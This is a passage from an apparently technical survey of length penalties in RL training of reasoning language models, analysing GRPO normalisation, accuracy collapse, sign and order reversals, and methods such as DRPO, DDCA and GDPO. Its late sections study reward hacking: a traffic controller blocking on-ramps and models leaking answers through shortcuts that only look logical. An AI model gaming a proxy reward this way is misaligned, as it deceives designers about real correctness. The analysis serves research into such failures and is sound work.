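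*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* goes further and argues that the advantage grows without limit as the answers in such a group approach the same length. Its two-answer example contradicts this. If the rewards differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also d/2. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, whether the answers differ by 4,000 tokens or by one. The proof in the appendix lets the standard deviation shrink while the difference in length stays fixed, which is impossible with two answers. Larger groups also have a limit. In a group of 16, the largest possible advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, which occurs when one reward differs from 15 identical ones.

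The pressure towards shorter answers therefore stays bounded, but it doesn't fade when answers are nearly equal in length. An ordinary penalty would have almost no effect at that point, while GRPO still rewards the shortest answer at full strength. This is enough to explain a slow decline towards very short answers.

The paper's formulas raise a more serious doubt. Its analysis gives a wrong answer a reward of −β × length, where β is the weight, so longer wrong answers score lower. But its first table and its formula appendix give the runs with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 a different term:

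−β × (1 − length ÷ limit)

Under this formula, a very short wrong answer scores about −β and one at the length limit scores 0, so training would favour longer wrong answers over shorter ones. If the formula is a misprint, the analysis still holds, but if the runs used it as printed, pressure to shorten wrong answers can't have caused the runs to collapse.

Two other methods that collapsed in these tests have the same problem. The formula listed for ReCut gives wrong answers a reward of −1 ÷ length, which also favours longer ones. The formula listed for GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer a flat −1, yet the method's accuracy fell from 88.8% at step 200 to 55.8%. The paper reports that all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one in six of the others. Of the collapsed methods whose formulas it lists, only the plain 0.3 penalty clearly rewards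 wrong answers for being shorter.

A simpler explanation covers all of these runs. When every answer in a group is right, the division also cancels the weight of the length term, which is why Arora and Zanette dropped it. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are right 44% of the time. A model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500 probably produces many all-correct groups when trained on similar problems, and each one pushes it towards shorter answers, even if wrong answers carry no length penalty. The Korean researchers propose a similar mechanism for the run with a weight of 0, but treat it as a separate and less common failure.

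If the division causes the problem, changing it should help. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the software used for these runs, describes a version without the division and another that divides by the whole batch's standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues did. In the earlier group of four wrong answers, the 1,000-token answer had an advantage of +1.21 whatever the weight. Dividing by a batch standard deviation of, say, 0.4 would instead make the penalty weaker as the weight shrinks. With a penalty of 0.3 × length ÷ 10,000, the answer's reward is 0.075 above the group's mean, so its advantage is +0.19. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.01 reduces that to about +0.006.

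A hard limit avoids the problem differently. All wrong answers score 0 and all correct answers within the limit score 1, so length affects training only when some correct answers exceed the limit.

Penalizing long wrong answers doesn't always cause a collapse, even with GRPO's usual division. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts up to 0.3 from wrong answers longer than their group's average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward from the start kept nearly the same average accuracy (62.9%, against 63.0% before), and its answers shortened from 6,818 tokens to 5,465. However, these figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they wouldn't show a later collapse. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, the penalty on wrong answers doesn't apply to those clearly shorter than the maximum length.

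### Restricting or delaying the penalty

Removing the length penalty from wrong answers is the most direct response to the collapse. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) explains that a wrong answer can fail in many ways, and penalizing its length may stop the model from exploring approaches it needs. Its method changes advantages directly, and reduces a long answer's advantage only if that advantage is positive and the model already solves the question often enough. If every answer in a group is right and the marks are equal, the advantages are all zero and length has no effect. This avoids the cancellation that would affect a length bonus inside the reward. In the paper's experiment, training with the length adjustment produced much shorter answers and earned similar rewards to training without it.

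A length bonus given only to correct answers offers less protection. Of the runs with a weight of 0, even the one that didn't collapse on MATH-500 fell from 30% to 10% on the 2025 AIME and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench.

Yuan and colleagues also delay the penalty. When they used Kimi k1.5's reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, answers quickly became very short and accuracy unstable, much as the same reward failed in the GR³ experiments. They set λ to 1, well below the limit of 2. Kimi k1.5's developers had applied the reward only in a later stage because it could harm early training.

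Their alternative, Short-RL, has three restrictions:

- Only correct answers receive a length term.
- Answers within a set distance of the shortest correct one, 200 tokens for the puzzles, all receive the same bonus.
- The length term switches off whenever accuracy falls too far below its best so far, by more than five percentage points for the puzzles.

The 200-token margin also limits the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer is right. Once all the answers fall within the margin, their rewards are equal and training no longer pushes the model to shorten them. When Yuan and colleagues reduced the margin to zero, answers became even shorter and accuracy dropped.

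On the logic puzzles, Short-RL reached 93% accuracy with 535 tokens per answer, compared with 79% and 2,632 for training without a length term. Adding Kimi k1.5's reward after ordinary training gave 82% and 763. In mathematics, the benefit of the extra restrictions is less clear. These are average accuracies over five tests, with tokens per answer, for three existing training setups:

| Training setup | No length term | Kimi reward added afterwards | Short-RL |
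|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 | 46.8%, 1,678 | 48.0%, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 | 43.3%, 621 | 42.9%, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 | 42.8%, 601 | 43.9%, 620 |

Delaying the length reward was enough to get most of the reduction in length with little loss of accuracy, even though Kimi k1.5's reward penalizes long wrong answers. Short-RL's clearer advantage is that it shortens answers during the main training run, so that run takes less compute. On the puzzles, the average answer during training fell from 1,477 tokens to 889.

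Jiang and colleagues also add the length term later, after rewarding correct answers in which the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply. This approach averaged 66.1% accuracy over four runs, while using both rewards from the start gave 62.6%.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The penalty can also depend on the model's current performance. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, treats length as a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training, because a fixed strength doesn't suit a model whose abilities are changing.

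*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* proposes ACOER, a method that gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. The bonus depends on a length budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and shrinks by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points.

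After 1,200 steps, the results were:

| Test | Before training | ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

Within MATH-500, answers shrank most on the easiest problems, by 79%, while accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest level, answers shrank by 53% and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a loss of about five problems. The drop may be chance, since accuracy rose on the 1,324 problems of MATH-Hard, but it could also be because hard problems need the reasoning that the bonus discourages.

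It's less clear that ACOER prevents the collapse for the reason its designers give. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight of the bonus. Lowering that weight when accuracy drops therefore can't reduce the pressure to shorten answers in those groups, and can help only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. The ACOER results also come from a single training run, and the two runs with a weight of 0 ended 25 points apart on MATH-500.

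## The case for comparing length only among correct answers

Even when a reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, GRPO can still train a model to avoid some correct answers, because it compares each answer's reward with an average over both correct and wrong answers. Several research groups therefore propose comparing a correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers.

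### How the sign reverses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, illustrate the problem with six answers to one question. Three are correct, with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and a length penalty leaves them with rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The three wrong answers score 0. The mean is 1.53 ÷ 6 = 0.255 and the standard deviation is 0.329, so the advantages are:

2,000 tokens, correct: (0.73 − 0.255) ÷ 0.329 = +1.44

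2,500 tokens, correct: (0.6 − 0.255) ÷ 0.329 = +1.05

4,000 tokens, correct: (0.2 − 0.255) ÷ 0.329 = −0.17

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.255) ÷ 0.329 = −0.77

This standard deviation is the square root of the sum of squared deviations divided by five. Dividing by six, as in the earlier examples, gives −0.18 and −0.85 for the last two lines.

The longest correct answer still ranks above the wrong ones, but training now makes it less likely. In an order reversal, it would score below a wrong answer. Changing the baseline can't fix a reversal, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the order.

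Both failures appear when Li, Chen and colleagues apply six published rewards to a group of ten answers. Eight are correct, and one of those has 6,400 tokens, far more than the rest. Four of the rewards have not come up yet. ALP penalises length more when more of the group's answers are correct, and HAPO compares each answer's length with that of the shortest correct answer found so far. LASER-D gives correct answers a bonus for staying within a target length. ShorterBetter penalises every answer, right or wrong, for differing in length from the group's shortest correct one.

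| Reward | Longest correct answer: reward, advantage | Better of the two wrong answers: reward, advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 0.63, −0.02 | 0, −0.72 | Sign reversal |
| ALP | 0.49, −0.32 | −0.10, −1.90 | Sign reversal |
| HAPO | 0.30, −0.10 | 0, −1.12 | Sign reversal |
| LASER-D | 1.00, −0.25 | 0, −1.94 | Sign reversal |
| L1-Max | 0, −1.48 | 0, −1.48 | Tie |
| ShorterBetter | −3.20, −2.53 | 0, −0.28 | Order reversal |

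HAPO gives negative advantages to six of the eight correct answers.

### Sign reversal mostly affects easy questions

When wrong answers score 0, there is a simple condition for sign reversal. Let p be the share of correct answers, r the reward of one correct answer and r̄ the average reward of all the correct ones. The group's mean is p × r̄, so the sign reverses when

r < p × r̄, or equally p > r ÷ r̄

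In the six-answer example, r ÷ r̄ is 0.2 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.39, and half of the answers are correct. But that example uses a very strong penalty, with rewards that match Arora and Zanette's formula at α = 1. At α = 0.4, the highest value they used in training, the 4,000-token answer would score 0.68 against a group mean of 0.40, and it would fall below the mean only if more than about 85% of the group were correct.

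*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two language models built by a single researcher, describes the effect in a real training run, where a length reward penalized correct solutions for being long once more than two-thirds of a group was right. The group of four from the first section would have the same threshold, because its long correct answer scored 0.4, its correct answers averaged 0.6, and 0.4 ÷ 0.6 is two-thirds.

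Rearranging the distance from the mean shows what the wrong answers contribute:

r − p × r̄ = (r − r̄) + (1 − p) × r̄

The first term compares the answer with other correct ones. The second is a bonus for being correct, which shrinks as more of the group gets the question right. Wrong answers in the group therefore help a long correct answer by lowering the mean. Sign reversal is unlikely on questions the model rarely solves, because the bonus is large, but on easy questions the bonus is too small to offset much of the length penalty.

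### Why some correct answers must fall below the mean

Li, Lou and colleagues, who developed GR³, prove that weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem when nearly every answer is right. Correct answers all earn the same reward before the length factor, so the longest one gets the lowest reward among them. If nearly all the answers are correct, the group's mean reward is close to the mean for the correct ones. The lowest reward among the correct answers can't exceed their mean, so the longest correct answer has an advantage of zero or less.

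For a very small α, GR³'s reward for a correct answer is roughly 1 − α × length ÷ average length. Its distance from the mean is then

−α × (length − average length of correct answers) ÷ average length

A smaller α brings the answer closer to the mean but never changes which side it is on.

This is exact only if every answer is correct. One wrong answer in a group of 16 lowers the mean reward to 15/16 of the correct answers' average, so every correct answer stays above the mean if the penalty is weak enough. For example, if one correct answer in that group is twice the average length and the others are about average, the long answer stays above the mean when α is below about 0.07. At GR³'s α of 0.33, an answer that long falls below the mean once about 80% of the group is correct.

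GR³'s calibration rule protects only a top-scoring answer of average length. When every answer in a group is right, even that protection fails unless all the lengths are equal, because the length factor falls steeply at first and then flattens. For example, at α = 0.33, answers of half and one and a half times the average length have factors of 0.858 and 0.669. Their mean is 0.764, so an answer of exactly average length, with a factor of 0.752, falls below the group's mean. GR³ discards all-correct groups for this reason. They are also the only groups where its impossibility result is exact.

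### A fault or the intended pressure?

If every answer in a group is right, a length penalty is meant to discourage the longer ones. The advantages sum to zero, so favouring the short answers means disfavouring the long ones.

Any method that maximises average reward, not just GRPO, tends to make correct answers with below-average rewards rarer. This would happen even if training simply reweighted answers in proportion to their rewards, as in the discussion of the covariance condition.

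This need not reduce accuracy. In the six-answer example, the correct answers' deviations from the mean sum to +0.765 and the wrong ones' to −0.765, so the update still favours correct answers overall. Sign reversal does harm when the long answers come from a more reliable approach, as in the earlier group of ten, because it pushes the model away from that approach.

### Clipping the advantage

The simplest remedy is to leave the reward unchanged and correct the advantage afterwards. When a correct answer has a negative advantage, Vollmer sets it to zero, which takes one line of code. In the six-answer example, the 4,000-token answer would then have no effect on training.

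*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) goes further with DEPO, a method that raises such an answer to the smallest positive advantage in its group. DEPO also stops wrong answers from getting a positive advantage, which can happen because its reward gives −1 to answers over the length limit and so lowers the mean. In the same example, the 4,000-token answer would move from −0.17 to +1.05, the same advantage as the 2,500-token one. The clip protects the longer answer but removes any reason to prefer the shorter one.

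With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO averaged 71.1% on four mathematics tests with 4,656 tokens per answer, while plain GRPO averaged 71.3% with 7,263. On the 2024 AIME, DEPO scored 52.7% and GRPO scored 55.0%. DEPO also weakens the training signal for text after the first correct statement of the answer, so these results don't isolate the effect of clipping.

### DRPO: weighting the correct answers

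Li, Chen and colleagues replace the group advantage altogether. Their method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), works in four steps:

1. Give each correct answer a length reward of 1 − length ÷ limit.
2. Calculate exp(length reward ÷ λ) for each correct answer, and divide by the average of these values over the correct answers only. This gives its weight.
3. Raise the probability of the correct answers according to their weights, and lower that of the wrong ones, concentrating on the wrong answers the model finds most likely.
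4. Limit how far each update can move the model.

The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Li, Chen and colleagues look for the distribution of correct answers that maximises average length reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the model's current distribution of correct answers. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. The solution multiplies each correct answer's current probability by exp(length reward ÷ λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger λ here means less pressure to be brief, whereas in additive shaping it means more.

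With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the three correct answers have length rewards of 0.75, 0.6875 and 0.5. Their weights are:

| λ | 2,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

No weight can be negative, so DRPO never pushes directly against a correct answer, but long correct answers can still become rare. If the model reached the target distribution at λ = 0.1, the 4,000-token answer's share of the correct answers would fall from a third to about 5%. The target is a form of multiplicative shaping that multiplies a correctness score of 0 or 1 by an exponential length factor.

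On GSM8K, DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 77%, from 1,563 tokens to 356, with a 1.1% loss in accuracy. The next-best method shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss. On average across four mathematics tests, DRPO shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 51% with a 2.6% loss, while Arora and Zanette's reward shortened them by 38% with a 7.1% loss.

These comparisons favour DRPO, but they don't isolate the effect of separating correct answers from wrong ones. Each figure compares a method with its own version without a length reward, and DRPO is built on DisCO, while the other methods use different algorithms. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DRPO's combined score for accuracy and length was only slightly higher than that of Arora and Zanette's reward, 0.297 against 0.251.

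On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's combined score was negative at all three values of λ, from −0.14 at λ = 0.5 to −0.73 at λ = 0.1. In this score, a 1% relative loss of accuracy cancels a 10% cut in length. By that standard, the loss of accuracy on hard questions outweighed the benefit of shorter answers, even without sign reversal.

### DDCA: a separate advantage for length

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary length penalties hurt accuracy. First, wrong answers that score 0 dilute the baseline, so a correct answer's length is in effect compared with p times the average length of correct answers instead of with that average. In the group of four, the correct answers average 4,000 tokens and make up half the group, so the baseline is 2,000. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can be too harsh on hard questions that need long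 reasoning and too mild on easy ones.

Their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates correctness and length separately. The correctness advantage is an answer's mark minus the average mark of the others in its group. For length, DDCA looks only at correct answers. It measures how many standard deviations each one is from their average length and uses an S-shaped function to turn this into a penalty between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the average penalty of the other correct answers and multiplies by p, the share of the group that is right. The total is

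correctness advantage − β × length advantage

For the six-answer group, the length penalties are 0.27, 0.40 and 0.80. With β = 0.2, the longest correct answer gets

correctness: 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.6

length: 0.5 × (0.80 − (0.27 + 0.40) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.23

total: 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.23 ≈ +0.55

The other correct answers get about +0.63 and +0.61, and the wrong ones −0.6.

DDCA also removes the fault in the earlier group of ten. With β = 0.2, the five long answers have total advantages of +0.95 and the five short ones −0.95, so training favours the more reliable approach. But much of this improvement comes from the mild penalty. An ordinary gated reward of 0.9 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short one would put the long answers 0.75 above the mean in total. DDCA can still give a correct answer a negative advantage. If seven of eight answers are right and one of those is much longer than the other six,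 the long answer's advantage is positive at β = 0.3 but negative at β = 0.5.

The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 give accuracy and average tokens:

| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Training without a length term | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
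| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

The ordinary penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest test. This is consistent with sign reversal, which mostly affects questions the model usually gets right, but not with the diluted baseline, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues expect to matter most on hard questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, since DDCA omits that step when computing advantages.

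They also removed each half of DDCA in turn:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| Without scaling by p | 86.3%, 3,044 | 21.9%, 8,992 |
| Without separating right from wrong | 86.5%, 3,973 | 25.4%, 11,111 |

Separation mainly saved tokens. Scaling the penalty by the share of correct answers helped accuracy on hard questions more, although the 4.6-point difference on the AIME amounts to only one or two problems. Without that scaling, the separated version scored no better on the AIME than the untrained model.

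### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach keeps wrong answers in the comparison but standardises correctness and length separately before combining them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a loss of information in GRPO. When two answers are each scored on two 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the answers differ on one reward in the first case and on both in the second. GDPO subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by its group standard deviation, adds the results, and then standardises the sum over the training batch.

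They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a length reward of 1 for answers within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME and the share of answers over the limit:

| Method | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Its score improved only when training combined separate normalisation with a length reward reserved for correct answers. When any answer could earn the length reward, models trained with either method first learned to give short answers, and correctness dipped. Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit.

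Separate normalisation can even create an order reversal. Suppose five of ten answers are correct, and the only one within the length limit is wrong. If length has a weight of 0.75, the plain sum gives the short wrong answer 0.75 and each long correct one 1. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for length, so after normalisation:

short wrong answer: −1 + 0.75 × 3 = +1.25

long correct answer: +1 − 0.75 × 0.33 = +0.75

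Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO weights each reward by the inverse of its spread within the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also calls this implicit reward weighting and argues that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers prevents a wrong short answer from ranking above a correct long one, but a correct long answer can still get a negative total advantage. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and eight of those are within the length limit, each long correct answer gets +0.26 for correctness and −1 for length, for a total of −0.74.

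Gating also correlates the length and correctness rewards, and Olaleye and colleagues show that adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation more than once. They remove the correlation before adding, but this can make the less important reward's weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics run where correctness and formatting were nearly identical by construction, the formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool-use tasks with three or four rewards, models trained with their method received more reward during training than those trained with GDPO, but were no more accurate on new problems.

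### What separation cannot fix

A method that compares length only among correct answers needs at least two of them. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, only about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain two or more correct answers. The method therefore adds no pressure to shorten most attempts at very hard questions. This is safe, but those attempts are often the longest.

DDCA can still penalize length too strongly on easy questions. Li, Lou and colleagues criticize Arora and Zanette's reward because a few extra tokens can incur a large penalty when answers are similar in length, and DDCA measures length the same way. Scaling the penalty by p doesn't help, because DDCA applies it at full strength when every answer is right.

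Graded rewards are harder still, because separating correct answers from wrong ones requires a cutoff. Suppose a designer counts any grade above 0.5 as correct. DRPO's weights depend only on length, so at λ = 0.1 a 2,000-token answer graded 0.51 would get about twelve times the weight of a 4,000-token answer graded 0.95, reversing their order by grade within the group counted as correct. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested DDCA only where correctness is binary and checkable.

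Passing every test is a natural threshold for correctness in programming, but essays and advice have no equivalent. Liu and colleagues reward code for the share of tests it passes, but give the length reward only to code that passes them all.

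## Whether the reversal is a misspecified objective

Whether an order reversal is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. In the running example, path A takes 8,000 tokens and reaches the right answer nine times in ten, while path B takes 500 tokens and reaches it three times in ten. At α = 0.5, the utility is 0.45 for path A and 0.60 for path B. If the product L × η matches what the designer wants, path B is the better choice and the reversal is not a mistake. But the product is a proxy objective with the wrong priority if the designer wants correctness first and brevity second.

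### Who would choose the short path

Suppose a program can check each answer, as with code that has to pass tests, and the model can try again after a failure. Sixteen attempts like B cost as many tokens as one attempt like A. If each succeeds independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.997

A single attempt like A succeeds with probability 0.9, so the short path is clearly better here.

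Now suppose the user gets one answer and can't check it. If a right answer is worth as much as V tokens cost, path A is better when

0.9V − 8,000 > 0.3V − 500, which means V > 7,500 ÷ 0.6 = 12,500

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 12,500 tokens cost 12.5 cents. Many correct answers are worth more than that, and anyone who needs such an answer should prefer path A.

The product is exactly right for a user whose right answers lose value with delay and whose wrong answers are worth nothing whenever they arrive. At α = 0.5, a right answer that takes four times as long is worth half as much to this user. Someone who can retry should instead rank paths by L ÷ length, which is the power law at α = 1. Someone who pays for every token, whether or not the answer is right, should subtract a cost rather than multiply.

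The utilities 0.45 and 0.60 are the same in every case, so we can't tell from them which of these users the designer had in mind. Chen and colleagues' formal objective is to maximise average utility, but they also describe the goal as reaching the correct answer while keeping the path concise, and they say their measure for ranking finished models works by "prioritizing correctness". By that standard, a reversal is an error in the objective.

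### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

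They also define two rewards as hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. A policy here is the probability a model gives to each path. "Always write A" has an average correctness of 0.9 and an average utility of 0.45, while "always write B" has 0.3 and 0.60. Correctness and utility are therefore hackable over any set that contains both policies.

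This definition is symmetric, so the same two policies that show the product is a bad proxy for correctness also show that correctness is a bad proxy for the product. The designer still has to specify which of the two is the true reward.

A penalty can be hackable even when it reverses no pair of paths. At α = 0.25, A has a utility of 0.64 and B has 0.42, and a hopeless path C has 0, so utility ranks all three paths by correctness. Compare a policy that always writes B with one that writes A half the time and C half the time:

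always B: correctness 0.30, utility 0.42

half A, half C: correctness 0.45, utility 0.32

The mixed policy is right more often but scores lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If a model can make any small change to its probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. The proof works because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, so two nonconstant rewards that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders within such a region must rank all policies there identically. A useful length penalty must score the shorter of two equally reliable paths higher, while correctness alone scores them the same. Every useful length penalty is therefore hackable with respect to correctness, whether the designer multiplies, adds or gates.

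For a finite list of policies, they prove that, given any reward, some other non-constant reward ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. Their proof gradually changes one reward into another and stops where two policies tie, just before they would swap places. If the model could only choose between always writing A, always writing B and always writing C, the critical α of 0.40 would be such a point, because A and B tie there and both still beat C.

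Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, both penalties are hackable under this definition, but at α = 0.25 a model that fully maximises utility still ends up with path A, which has the highest correctness. At α = 0.5 it ends up with B. The definition therefore can't help a designer choose between the two penalties.

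### Hacking relative to the starting model

The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* does separate the two penalties. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over a starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to cut commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a controller trained to increase average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

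Here correctness is the true reward and utility at α = 0.5 is the proxy. If the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, the two correlate at about 0.58 and the model is right 40% of the time. The highest-utility policy always writes B and is right 30% of the time, which is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. At α = 0.25 the highest-utility policy always writes A, so there is no hacking.

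The verdict also depends on how many hopeless attempts the model makes at the start. Let C make up a share r of the paths, with A and B equally common:

- Below r = 1/14, or about 7%, the correlation is negative. Utility doesn't qualify as a proxy at all, so the definition doesn't apply.
- Between 7% and 50%, the model starts with a correctness of 0.6 × (1 − r), which is above 0.3. Optimising utility lowers it to 0.3, which counts as hacking.
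- Above 50%, the model starts below 0.3, so optimising utility makes it more accurate. There is no hacking.

At r = 60%, for example, accuracy rises from 24% to 30%, although always writing A would have given 90%. The definition misses this lost accuracy because it only covers harm relative to the starting model. A designer who wanted correctness first would object to the lost accuracy as well as to the harm.

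*Correlated Proxies* also proves a lower limit on the true reward after training. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and a correlation of r between the two rewards, the limit is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly as the new policy concentrates on paths the starting one rarely wrote.

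For the three equally common paths, one round of reweighting by utility gives a proxy gain of 0.73 and a χ² of 0.53. The formula then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.23 standard deviations, so correctness must be at least 0.49. Actual correctness is 0.557. If the model moves all the way to path B, the proxy gain is 0.98 and χ² is 2. The guaranteed correctness falls to 0.29, below the starting 0.40, and actual correctness is 0.30. A positive correlation at the start therefore keeps correctness from falling early in training, but not once training has moved the model far enough.

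The remedy, then, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In a chat experiment, the researchers used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model earned a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2, while training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. The usual KL penalty gave 16.8, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

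### How this differs from ordinary reward hacking

The covariance condition is nearly the same as the first part of this definition. Correlation and covariance always have the same sign, so both conditions require correctness and the score to rise together over the paths that a particular model writes. Both can hold at the start and fail later. In the earlier table of repeated reweighting, correctness had fallen below its starting level by the sixth round, at which point the reweighting counts as hacking under this definition.

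Designers usually resort to a proxy because they can't write down or measure what they want, but here the proxy contains the true term, and dividing S by η gives L back. The error is also a known function of length, so anyone with the likelihoods and lengths of a sample of paths can calculate before training which pairs will reverse, and at what α. A traffic engineer could not have found the on-ramp trick from a sample of human driving, because people hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp.

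An order reversal is therefore more like a badly chosen tradeoff than a loophole. The designer sets how much reliability the reward gives up for a shorter answer, and the model is optimized for that tradeoff. The objective is still misspecified if the designer would reject the tradeoff, but the designer can find this out with a calculation.

That holds only as far as L measures real correctness. A path can make the reference answer more likely without containing sound reasoning. Chen and colleagues call reward hacking a "fundamental paradigm problem" for proxy objectives, and say that their safeguards can't fully prevent a model from finding shortcuts that only look logical.

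The main safeguard is the filter described earlier, which scores answer-guided paths without the answer and is meant to expose gaps that the visible answer hides. For example, a path might include the claim that a result follows by symmetry but skip the derivation. Without the answer, such text should help the model no more than its usual attempts do, so the path scores zero.

The check can still miss a path that leaks the answer before the end, and the length factor makes this worse. Suppose the model's usual likelihood is 0.2. A short path that leaks the answer might have L close to 1 and η at its upper limit of 2, so it scores ln(1 ÷ 0.2) × 2 ≈ 3.2. Path A, which does not leak the answer and has L = 0.9, scores 0.75.

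The check also cannot prevent an order reversal. Path B's likelihood of 0.3 is a true measurement, made without the answer, yet B still beats A at this baseline with a score of 0.81. The check makes L more trustworthy but does not change how the score trades L against length.

### Strict priority

A designer who wants correctness first could rank it strictly above brevity instead of setting how much correctness to trade for brevity. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to train a model with rewards ranked this way. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Similarly, training maximises the first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first.

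No single score can rank policies by accuracy first and brevity second, whether the designer adds or multiplies. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval of scores, so that a shorter policy could outscore a longer one at the same level without outscoring a more accurate one. A policy's accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1, which gives more levels than there can be non-overlapping intervals on the number line. Individual answers marked 0 or 1 have only two levels, so a small enough added penalty can keep every correct answer above every wrong one, but the same penalty can't keep every more accurate policy above every less accurate one.

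Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difference between a product reward and strict priority for correctness to the continuity assumption in the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers a short right answer to a long right answer, and a long right answer to a wrong one. Under continuity, some gamble between the short right answer and the wrong one is exactly as good as the long right answer. If a product reward gives the short right answer 1, the long one 0.5 and the wrong one 0, that gamble is a coin toss. Under strict priority, no such gamble exists because any chance of being wrong makes the gamble worse than the long right answer.

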